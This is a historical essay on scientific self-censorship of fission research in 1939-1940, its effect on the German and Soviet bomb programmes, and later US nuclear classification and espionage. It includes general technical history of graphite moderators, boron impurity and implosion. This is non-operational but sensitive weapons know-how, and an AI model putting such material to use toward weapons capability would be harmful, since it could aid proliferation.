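Szilard tried to keep Berkeley from publishing the next step. In letters of 12 July and 6 August to Ernest Lawrence there, Szilard (1940) asked him to keep the result "a closely guarded secret" if slow neutrons turned out to split the new element. He gave no detailed reasons in the first letter, since he did not know whether Berkeley was looking into the question, but offered to send them himself or through official channels. Any such warning carried a risk, because whoever read it would learn which measurement mattered. By August Szilard was more worried about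 newspapers than about journals, because he expected officials would probably ask for a delay if Berkeley sent a paper to the *Physical Review*.

Scientists at Berkeley cooperated with the voluntary censorship. In January 1941 McMillan and three colleagues submitted a paper on what they suspected was element 94, plutonium. Three of the four confirmed the discovery in a second paper that March. Both papers stayed unpublished until after the war.

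### How Breit's committee worked

Gregory Breit, a theoretical physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a way to reach authors Szilard did not know. Long conversations with Szilard and Wigner, his longtime friends, had convinced him that secrecy was necessary. He had just become a member of the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him a place in the Division of Physical Sciences of its National Research Council. At a division meeting, he proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals. Breit told Weart (1975), in *Gregory Breit*, that some people at the meeting were sceptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who later conceded the point to him.

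Accounts differ on when Breit made his proposal. The Smyth Report dates it to the division's meeting in April 1940, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. Both may be right, because according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, Breit made the proposal in the spring and the committee took formal shape in June. If so, Breit's plan was under way before McMillan and Abelson's letter appeared, and the protests helped it advance.

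The Reference Committee, as its founders called it, covered every field of possible military interest, although its main purpose was to control papers on uranium. Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, chaired it. The other members were Breit, Pegram, the Columbia chemist Harold Urey, W. M. Clark, H. Fletcher, E. B. Fred, L. H. Weed and E. G. Wever. Breit chaired the first subcommittee, on fission, whose other members were Pegram, Urey, Wigner, Briggs and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. Breit recalled describing its subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

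An editor who received a paper on fission sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to all the members of the subcommittee, who mailed back their comments, and he then told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee released the papers it considered innocuous and withheld the rest, which under Breit's plan would go only to a limited number of researchers. He told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or some other form, each with its original date and an acknowledgement of the author's public spirit.

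Sources differ on how much the editors had to judge for themselves. The Smyth Report says they sent papers "where the advisability of publication was in doubt", while the National Academies history says the journals agreed to submit every paper on uranium. An editor might have seen nothing doubtful in a letter about a new element, such as McMillan and Abelson's, but a rule covering every uranium paper would have required the journal to submit it.

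The procedure had no government authority behind it, and nobody could punish an editor who ignored it. Weart stresses that physicists ran all of it without government participation, but Briggs sat on the subcommittee while he chaired the government's uranium committee, which became the only channel through which American nuclear scientists could exchange results. The subcommittee's members also saw unpublished work early, so the several who were doing uranium research themselves could keep up with the field despite the secrecy.

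Breit chose readers he personally trusted and did not wait for official clearance. He included Fermi but left out Szilard because, as he remembered it, there was prejudice against Szilard. He also had great trouble over the physicist Hans Bethe, whom someone in a high position considered unreliable.

Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission. Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the wider committee. The two bodies behind it announced the policy publicly. TIME reported their "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret.

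Neither Weart nor the Smyth Report gives the number of papers that Breit's group read or withheld. The nearest thing to a count is a list that Tate drew up at the *Physical Review* in March 1946 of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that had been voluntarily withheld from print during the war (*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, APS News, 2024). The list covers only one journal, though the most important one for this subject, and leaves out papers that physicists never wrote because they knew they could not publish them. Even so, the figure suggests that a few people reading manuscripts by post could handle the work.

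### Did the authors get their credit?

In 1945 Smyth could only hope that the authors would receive proper professional credit after the war. Tate began to arrange this the following spring. He had consulted the authors, who wanted to publish, and he thought the Smyth Report had already indicated everything in their letters. But he expected criticism, so on 5 March 1946 he offered Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop publication.

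Condon agreed that further delay would only harm research, but because of what he called "spy scare hysteria", he advised Tate to write to Richard Tolman, who had recently headed the committee on declassifying the bomb project's work. Tolman replied on 4 April that a withheld article still belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor was legally obliged to consult anyone. He added that, as a prudent man, he would still seek advice before publishing, since an article might violate the Espionage Act. Legally, the papers had been withheld voluntarily throughout the war, but by 1946 their editor no longer felt free to release them on his own judgement.

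Many of the withheld papers, including the two plutonium papers of 1941, came out in the *Physical Review* of April 1946. Bernstein, in *Secrets*, reproduces the note that the journal attached to another Berkeley paper on plutonium that year. In it, the journal gave the date it had received the paper and explained that the authors had voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war and that the text had been cut to meet declassification rules. Breit had promised something close to this. In 1951 McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, an author of both 1941 papers, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Discoverers can evidently keep their credit despite a five-year delay when nobody else is able to publish first. The prize is much weaker evidence about how the delay affected scientists who wrote minor papers or were looking for a post in 1941.

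Szilard fared worse, although Tate was willing to print his reactor paper in its original form. In August 1946 Szilard told Tate that the Army had asked him not to publish it for the time being, and it later became a declassified report of the bomb project. The decision to publish was no longer entirely Szilard's, even though he had first withheld the paper before the government paid for any of his research.

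### What had changed since 1939

| | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Szilard and a few other refugees, writing privately | Breit, through the National Research Council |
| Consent needed from | Every laboratory with results, including Joliot's | Editors of American journals |
| Who decides what to withhold | Not settled | A subcommittee of six scientists |
| Reward for withholding | A certified date of receipt | The original date, later publication and a public acknowledgement |
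| Rivals free to publish | Joliot's group in Paris | None in Britain, France or Germany |
| State of the war | Five months away | France collapsing |

The fall of France made the plan much easier to accept. Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Editors and leading scientists agreed to the plan while German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army. But the defeat cannot explain how the effort began. If the Smyth Report's date is right, Breit made his proposal before Germany attacked France on 10 May, and Szilard and Anderson had withheld their papers by then too. The war in general and the report of uranium research in Berlin better explain those first steps.

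The plan needed an insider to present it, and Breit had the standing that Szilard lacked. He belonged to the National Academy, and the catalogue of the American Physical Society's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947* describes both him and Tate as editors of the journal, so other editors received his request as a colleague's proposal. Szilard's position in Washington was getting worse. On 15 June 1940 he, Fermi, Wigner and others met there as a technical committee on uranium, and Briggs began by telling them that the committee would dissolve at the end of the meeting. If the project failed, he explained, Congress might ask why the government had spent money on the advice of people who were not American citizens of long standing. Yet Breit got the plan largely from these outsiders, and Szilard had done much of the work behind its success. He had helped to convert Breit, and he had asked Urey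 to try to set up a committee on fission publications before he knew of Breit's.

Tate's position as gatekeeper and the certified date, two of the features that seem to explain the success, already existed in 1939. But that year the organisers used Tate mainly to find authors they could try to persuade. In 1940 the editors sent papers for review, so the scheme no longer depended on authors agreeing to it or seeing the danger.

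A certified date was also more valuable in 1940 because rivals were less likely to publish first. Joliot's group had been free to do so in 1939. A year later the French and British were keeping their own work secret, and rivals at other American universities faced review by the same subcommittee. Joliot had said in 1939 that he would accept an agreement if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. The war had nearly produced such an agreement without negotiation. Soviet physicists remained outside it, but the Americans did not make their own restraint conditional on Soviet participation.

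The system also lasted because the government began paying for uranium research in the autumn of 1940, after the censorship had started. Columbia signed the first contract under the new National Defense Research Committee, for $40,000, in November, and a year later there were sixteen projects worth about $300,000. This money gave physicists salaries and laboratories for work they could not publish, although it was not the special fund Szilard had suggested. Breit, who spent much of the war on other weapons, later came to believe that many scientists on the bomb project had wanted it because it let them pursue their own interests and prepare for careers after the war. As most American physicists moved into war work, the number of papers that editors sent to the censorship committee fell almost to zero.

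## Did the secrecy slow the German and Soviet bomb programmes?

Withholding papers in 1940 probably slowed Germany only a little, because Germany never attempted a bomb on an industrial scale and lacked graphite pure enough for the kind of reactor the Americans were keeping secret. In the Soviet Union, at least one physicist concluded from the missing papers that the Americans had a secret project. The failure to keep research secret in 1939 had more visible effects. Within weeks of the French publications, physicists in Britain and Germany were warning their governments.

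### Warnings to governments in 1939

According to Weart, the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, published on 22 April 1939, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth of Hamburg wrote separately to the War Office. Weart adds that the news may have prompted letters about uranium that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about this time.

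The German dates fit this account badly. Joos wrote on 22 April, after his colleague Wilhelm Hanle had given a talk on a uranium reactor, and Harteck and Groth wrote two days later. Joos is very unlikely to have been reacting to a paper that came out in London that day. He and Hanle more likely knew the French team's first paper, which was in print before Weisskopf sent his telegram of 31 March. If so, Joliot could not have prevented Joos's letter by accepting the plan.

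German physicists also had sources at home. Nikolaus Riehl was chief scientist of the Auer company, which had uranium to sell. He approached the Army in July after reading the article by Siegfried Flügge of Berlin. Badash and colleagues write that the possibility of a bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939, which is a good reason not to trace any national programme to a single paper.

The German authorities were slow to act. Harteck waited until August for an answer, and the Army Ordnance Office took over the research only around the outbreak of war, when it called physicists to a meeting in Berlin on 16 September. If an agreement had kept the French and American figures unpublished until then, it would have had little official German work to delay.

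### How Bothe and Jensen measured carbon

The success of 1940 is harder to judge, and most of the debate is about the carbon measurement that Pegram asked Fermi to keep secret. German physicists were also looking for a moderator for natural uranium, and their main candidates were carbon and heavy water. When the war began, the only large producer of heavy water was a Norwegian factory that made about 20 litres a year. Carbon was plentiful, but nobody knew exactly how many neutrons it absorbed.

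Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the area of an imaginary target that a neutron must hit to be absorbed. It is measured in millibarns, each 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading theorist, estimated 3 millibarns for carbon. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated in April 1940 that a reactor of uranium and carbon would stop multiplying neutrons if carbon's cross section reached 7.8 millibarns.

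Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the decisive measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) includes a translation of their report. They built a sphere 110 centimetres across from Siemens electrographite, the purest carbon that German industry made in quantity, placed a neutron source at its centre and lowered it into water. The water slowed the escaping neutrons, and some of them drifted back into the graphite. Detectors 6 and 50 centimetres from the centre showed how quickly the number of these returning neutrons fell towards the centre. To separate them from neutrons that had slowed down inside the graphite, Bothe and Jensen repeated the measurement with cadmium around the sphere to block the returning neutrons, and took the difference.

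The result was the diffusion length L, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. The absorption cross section follows from it:

σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²),

where N is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre and σₛ the cross section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus. Heisenberg's estimate implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. Bothe and Jensen found 36, and because L is squared, the graphite was absorbing about three times as strongly as he had expected.

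To check whether impurities were responsible, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and pressed the remaining 3.3 grams of ash into a disk. If impurities explained the extra absorption, the disk should have absorbed about 25 per cent of the slow neutrons, but it absorbed only 7 per cent. They concluded that carbon itself absorbed strongly, at about 7.5 millibarns, and could hardly serve as a moderator with ordinary uranium.

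The missing absorber was boron, which captures slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon. Hanle later found about seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms in the Siemens graphite, enough to absorb more neutrons than the carbon did. Some of this boron had combined with oxygen and escaped as vapour during the burning. Bothe thought this very unlikely, because the factory had already heated the graphite to far higher temperatures. He had also used a scattering figure from Heisenberg that was about a fifth too low, which inflated his result.

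Heisenberg later blamed Bothe for leaving air between the blocks. Park and colleagues simulated the experiment and found that even 1 per cent air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns, more than twice the value Bothe's data support.

### Could Fermi's figure have corrected the error?

In the spring of 1940, Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section at 3.0 millibarns but did not publish the figure. Weart argues that if they had, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed", because German physicists gave up on carbon after their own measurement and never obtained enough heavy water. He adds that Soviet physicists did not seriously consider carbon at first, and that the French team, which escaped to England in 1940, led the British to think it unlikely to work too. Publishing the figure could have turned all of them towards carbon, including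 America's future allies.

Park and colleagues dispute the German part of this argument. The figure would not have been new to German physicists, because Heisenberg had already estimated it. German physicists also knew about boron. In March 1940 Joos called it the most dangerous impurity and reported that even a current of 300 amperes would not drive it out of graphite. In April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment, Hanle wrote that boron might explain the whole discrepancy and suggested how it could have escaped from the ash.

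A published measurement by Fermi would still have carried more weight than a theoretical estimate, and Bothe would have had it before he began. But the Army Ordnance Office circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. Germany's own secrecy may have done more than American secrecy to keep the error from being corrected.

Fermi's figure was probably a lucky mistake. Park and colleagues put the figure for pure carbon at about 3.2 millibarns, but Fermi had used commercial graphite, which contained impurities and should have given a higher value. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns.

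The main objection concerns materials. Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data:

| Graphite | Absorption as measured in the war (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent parts per million of boron (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, from Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
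| National Carbon, purified for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Even after correction, the Siemens graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American product. The difference came mostly from the coke used to make the graphite. Coke is the residue of heated coal or oil. Heating drives out other impurities but leaves the boron, so manufacturers need coke that contains little boron. American physicists found such a coke, made from Pennsylvania oil, in the winter of 1941–42. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind.

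The Americans came close to giving up graphite as well. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe's measurement, Fermi burned a sample and found that the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as he expected. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping during the burning, but a physicist at National Carbon thought any such loss would be small. At the time, Szilard thought beryllium and heavy water looked more promising than graphite.

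In 1947, however, the former director of the Siemens works wrote to Heisenberg that his firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked for it. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant graphite heated to higher temperatures, which would still have contained its boron. He was also talking about laboratory quantities, whereas the Americans ordered about 250 tons for their first reactor.

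The German Army's review of the project, dated February 1942, is the strongest evidence against Weart's case. In it, the Army acknowledged that the graphite had contained boron and that the true absorption of carbon was probably lower than Bothe's figure. The Army still rejected carbon, on the ground that it was "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity". By then it knew roughly what it would have learned from Fermi's figure.

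This leaves open what would have happened in 1940. In June of that year Bothe still favoured carbon and wanted to assemble a test reactor at once, and an encouraging figure from Fermi would have strengthened his argument. German physicists would have had perhaps eighteen more months to look for purer carbon, though it is doubtful that they could have found tonnes of it.

### The bomb that Germany did not try to build

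Even a working reactor would have been only the first step towards a bomb. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) used the costs and timetable of the American project to estimate what Germany could have done. They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. It might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944, but only if it had started a coordinated, aggressive project by about mid-1940.

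That was just when American physicists began to withhold their results, so publication would have come at the most dangerous moment. To make a difference, it would also have had to lead Germany to spend far more. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime nuclear budget, against about 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

The German government made the opposite choice. In the winter of 1941–42, with its forces halted outside Moscow, the Army decided that it could justify uranium research only if the work was certain to have an application in the foreseeable future. After the February review, it handed the research over to civilian control. The physicists kept working on heavy-water reactors, but their last one, at Haigerloch in 1945, never sustained a chain reaction.

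Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker (2024), the leading historian of the project, concludes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that they worked as hard as they could with what they had but did not mount an industrial effort, so whether they tried depends on what trying means. Popp and colleagues reject the claim that they worked as hard as they could. In their view the German bomb programme did not fail, because it "was never started", and nobody asked the scientists for the kind of analysis a government could base a decision on.

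Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, disputes another of Walker's claims, that by the summer of 1942 nobody in Britain or the United States had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics either. Reed, who also wrote the 2026 paper with two others, replies that British and American reports from 1940 and 1941 had already dealt with critical mass, explosive yield and premature detonation. Reed's argument is stronger on this point, because those reports were detailed enough to guide decisions.

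If German physicists lacked this understanding, the most valuable secret of 1940 may have been Frisch and Peierls's estimate of how little uranium-235 a bomb needs, rather than the carbon measurement. In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein says that by about 1941 the Americans thought bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort. Then a British committee reported that the United States might be able to build them without great difficulty, which changed the minds of key officials. Publishing the estimate might have had a similar effect in Berlin. But Frisch and Peierls kept it secret in Britain, so neither Szilard nor Breit's committee was responsible for keeping it out of print.

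### What the silence gave away

A sudden lack of papers can reveal secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. Two years later Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through foreign journals and found nothing on fission. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

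Some retellings of this popular story contain errors. The Linda Hall Library, for example, has Flerov searching *Physical Review Letters*, a journal that began in 1958. But Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, accepts the main point and adds that Flerov noticed nobody was citing his own discovery. This detail makes the story convincing because it was better evidence of secrecy than a general shortage of papers, which the war alone could have caused.

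The letter's effect is less clear. According to Scientific Russia's short biographical article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on a nuclear project. Soviet spies would have reported the project even if Flerov had not noticed the silence.

Soviet scientists also did not need the silence to give them the idea of a bomb. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), written in February 1941, urged the military use of atomic energy on the basis of recent papers, most of them published abroad. Western journals had helped persuade Maslov that a chain reaction was possible, and their later silence suggested to another Soviet scientist that foreign governments were taking it seriously.

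German physicists had the same evidence and apparently drew no conclusion from it. In 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Otto Hahn remarked that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. His date was a few months too early, but he had noticed the gap, at least in retrospect. Yet the news of Hiroshima astonished most of those whose reactions were recorded. Wellerstein warns that the transcripts are a tricky source because the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded and some of them said very little.

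Better evidence comes from a radio station that the FBI ran through a captured German agent. By early February 1945 the Germans had used it to ask where the United States was producing heavy water, in what quantities and by what method. As Wellerstein points out, whoever wrote the questions did not know that the Americans had already built huge graphite reactors. The choice of graphite as a moderator had therefore stayed secret for almost five years, first through Pegram's request to Fermi and later through government secrecy.

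The German scientists also believed that they were ahead of everyone else. That belief may have been the most useful effect of Allied secrecy. The German government decided in 1942 that a bomb could wait, and it might have reconsidered if it had known how much the Americans were spending, though no document shows that it would have.

### Grace's assessment and the race with Germany

Katja Grace assessed Szilard's efforts in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her conclusions, his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (averaged over the ways events might have gone) but may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In the spring of 1940 nobody in New York could know that Germany would lack pure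 coke or that its Army would lose interest, so withholding the carbon measurement was a sensible precaution even if it mattered little.

That judgement fits the evidence on graphite. The summary's further conclusion that Joliot's publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes is too strong. The letters of April 1939 led to research, which in Germany never became a weapons programme.

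Fear of a German bomb affected the Allies more than German research did. By Reed's account, Walker's core argument is that the German project mattered because this fear spurred the Allied effort. This supports the harsher conclusion that the scientists who urged the United States to get ahead of Hitler were racing nobody, and mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

The timing counts partly against that conclusion. In 1939 and 1940 the German Army was directing uranium research, and if Popp and colleagues are right, Germany could still have chosen to pursue plutonium bombs with some small chance of success. Between the autumn of 1941 and the middle of 1942, Germany lowered the priority of the work while the United States expanded it. The belief in a race was therefore reasonable at first, but it became wrong just as the Americans committed themselves to the work.

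There were also causes other than fear. Wellerstein told Grace he doubted that Einstein's 1939 letter had changed the date of the bomb at all, and the 1941 British report persuaded officials because it said a bomb was feasible. That finding was more alarming, though, because Germany might be building a bomb too.

Secrecy made it harder for the Allies to correct their overestimate of the German bomb programme. German physicists had stopped publishing on fission when the war began, so the Allies could not tell from the journals how small the German effort was. Heisenberg later said he had tried to get Niels Bohr to discourage Allied scientists from working on a bomb, on the grounds that German scientists were not building one. Reed thinks that such a message, if Heisenberg ever gave it, would probably have looked like disinformation and encouraged the Allies to continue.

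## What did government classification achieve after 1942, and what did it cost?

Classification hid the details of the American bomb project from Germany and the American public until August 1945, but not from the Soviet Union, which copied an American design for its first bomb. After the war, people with no access to secret documents worked out several of the protected ideas, but knowing the ideas did not give them plutonium or enriched uranium. Secrecy was therefore most useful where it covered the engineering needed to make those materials. It also did harm, including a loss to later invention that economists have measured.

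### From colleagues to employees

Gregory Breit's committee had depended on editors and authors who shared its aims. The National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt approved in June 1940, paid for research and could choose who did it. Most of its members were civilians, and they first had to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American rules, reports that all members took an oath of allegiance and required their staff to do the same. Chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and key employees needed clearance from the Army or the Navy.

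The committee also adopted compartmentalisation, under which each person received only the classified information their task required. Leading scientists had introduced this rule themselves, though many people assume the Army invented it. Scientists on the bomb project later complained bitterly about it. After the war, the committee's secretary conceded that it could go too far and probably had, but he still thought it had made the services more willing to share their secrets with civilians.

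The Army took charge of the uranium work in June 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. His officers split factory blueprints among different people and spread orders for raw materials over several suppliers to disguise their purpose. Groves did not show even his laboratory heads the whole project, because he thought they would find so much of scientific interest that they would be "frittering from one thing to another". At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, the colour of a badge showed what its wearer could know. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, relaxed the system by holding a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge, which gave access to technical secrets, as Bernstein recounts.

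The government no longer had to persuade every research group to keep its results secret, because it employed nearly all of them. Frédéric Joliot had been free to refuse the pact of 1939, but a Manhattan Project physicist who published would have lost his job and laboratory and faced prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917.

Newspapers did not work for the government, and their compliance with wartime censorship was voluntary. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the Office of Censorship, which screened American periodicals during the war and from 1943 included "atom smashing" and "atomic splitting" on its list of sensitive subjects. The government could prosecute an official who leaked, but it almost never prosecuted a newspaper, partly because the Constitution protects the press and partly because a trial would have publicized the secret.

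Outsiders noticed a good deal anyway. The *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943 reported that physics laboratories had used most of that year's uranium for research on its isotopes "as a source of energy". Oppenheimer told senators in December 1945 that a year earlier probably every physicist in the country had known what Los Alamos was doing, but that they didn't talk about it because doing so was against the national interest. Even under classification, the secret depended partly on the voluntary silence of people who had signed no secrecy agreement.

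### The Smyth Report as a boundary

After Hiroshima, the tens of thousands of people who had worked on the project needed to know what they could say about it. The government responded by releasing the Smyth Report within a week of the bombing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the project, gives several reasons for the decision. Officials thought that the public of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the report's contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear what people could and could not discuss. Groves feared that uncontrolled leaks would "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

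The most technical matters stayed secret. The report barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium and omitted implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. It described at length the enormous industrial effort needed to make plutonium and enriched uranium.

Groves guarded advanced details, but his critics believed a rival would save more time by learning the general outline of what had worked. The historian Michael Gordin, whose work the espionage study draws on, thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet managers used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems in separating isotopes and as a primer for thousands of newly drafted engineers. But they also had stolen documents to fill its gaps, so its usefulness to them is weak evidence of how much it would have helped a country without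 spies.

### Restricted Data

After the war, a bill put to Congress in December 1945 would have left basic nuclear science open and restricted only the related technical information. It defined basic science to include any result that could be achieved, but not the processes for achieving it. One witness told the Senate that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and Congress gave up trying to separate them. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada also strengthened the case for tight control when it broke early in 1946.

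The Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946. It set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the category of Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". The category also covered data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power.

This law reversed the default of 1940, when a paper was published unless Breit's reviewers stopped it. Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until officials act to release it. This applies even to information that doesn't come from the government, so a private citizen could work out Restricted Data and have no right to tell anyone about it. According to Wellerstein, the penalties in the 1946 Act included death. The present law, *42 USC 2274*, allows life imprisonment for anyone who discloses such data in order to injure the United States or help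 a foreign nation.

The Commission used its new authority on the press in March 1950, when *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. At the Commission's request, the magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. Bernstein, who knew Bethe well, writes that nobody was more scrupulous about secrets than Bethe, and that the Commission thought it was a revelation that he was writing on the subject at all.

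### What Soviet spies delivered

Compartmentalisation offers no protection against a spy who needs the information for his job. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, came to the United States as a physicist on the project. Ted Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1944, when he was 19. Hall said he did this because the Soviet Union should not come to a peace conference open to blackmail. The project needed rare talent quickly, so it could not be choosy about whom it hired.

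Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which mattered because Soviet leaders worried that a single report might be American disinformation. The heads of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. They tested a copy of the American design in August 1949.

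The stolen design also weakened the American and British attempt to control uranium. The two countries had bought up most of the world's high-quality ore, which left the Soviet Union short of it. Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it for a simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium bombs need implosion, which the spies had described.

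*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spying "within a few years", so espionage probably saved it only a modest amount of time, although even that may have mattered strategically. Any such estimate is a guess, because there was no Soviet bomb project without spying to compare against. Stalin chose to copy the American path because he thought it the fastest and most reliable, so his choice does not show that his physicists lacked ideas of their own.

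### What outsiders could work out

In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show that the bomb could not stay secret. They had worked on radar during the war, had no access to the Manhattan Project and were not experts in the subjects they took on. They divided up the topics, gave each other seminars based on prewar papers and the Smyth Report, and turned their notes into a book. Its eleventh chapter described, in simplified form, how a symmetrical implosion could set off a bomb, at a time when even the word "implosion" was taboo among officials.

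The publisher grew nervous, and the authors agreed to let the War Department see the manuscript. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, advised officials to say nothing about it. He pointed out that officials could ask the authors to drop the whole subject of how to assemble a bomb, but that any narrower request would give secrets away by confirming that the marked passages were correct.

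Groves insisted on the cut because he preferred to make potential enemies work out implosion for themselves. The authors gave in, and the book came out in late 1948. By then it was out of date, and almost nobody noticed it. Officials did not declassify implosion until 1951. The deletion kept the idea from readers of American textbooks, but the Soviet government already had the full design.

This episode is weaker evidence for this argument than it looks, because they had found only a principle, not a working design. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked at Los Alamos, also suspected that they had picked up hints by chatting with physicists who had been there.

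The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, later ran a much stricter test, the Nth Country Experiment, named after the question of which country would next get nuclear weapons. The laboratory wanted to see whether a few capable physicists, new to the subject and using only open literature, could produce a credible weapon design (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began in May 1964 and worked half-time. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

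The rules guarded against the kind of leak that Parsons had suspected. The three could use the laboratory's computers and ask its staff for technical support, but only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by their reaction. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem than the simpler type dropped on Hiroshima. They had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted the final one a year later. The work took three person-years in total. The experiment formally ended on 10 April 1967.

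The laboratory judged the design a success. Dobson recalled Frank telling the designers that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the surviving documents, quotes his account.

The experiment does not show that secrecy was useless in 1945. Dobson and his colleagues knew from the outset that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of later work on explosives and reactors. Frank thought they ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and said that not just any three physicists could have done the same. The three sent written questions to senior weapons staff, who stood in for the laboratories a real country would have needed. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment did not test the workshop skills that people learn only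 by practice.

The reports are still heavily censored. Government reviewers have removed even the list of unclassified publications that the three men consulted, reasoning that a guide to the useful ones would help someone build a bomb.

The government had made a similar argument in court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. When the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details, the Department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data. The editors refused to cut them, and the government asked a federal court to stop publication. The editors said Morland had used material open to any diligent reader. Government lawyers answered that public facts can become dangerous when somebody puts them together.

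Judge Robert Warren ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article without a large industrial base and a body of skilled scientists. But he thought it could offer a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", and that even delaying the spread of such weapons was valuable. One of his examples came from the 1930s, when French physicists overlooked how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

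The order lasted only six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-bomb case*. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979. Warren was right that recognising the relevant facts takes skill, which is why a good compilation can be worth protecting. But Morland had shown that a freelance writer could do it, and a court order against one magazine did nothing to stop others from doing the same.

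### Why materials were harder to get than ideas

Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the hardest part of the project had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium, and that building a bomb from it was easier. The Livermore figures support this. The design took three working years, but the plants to make plutonium for it would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred.

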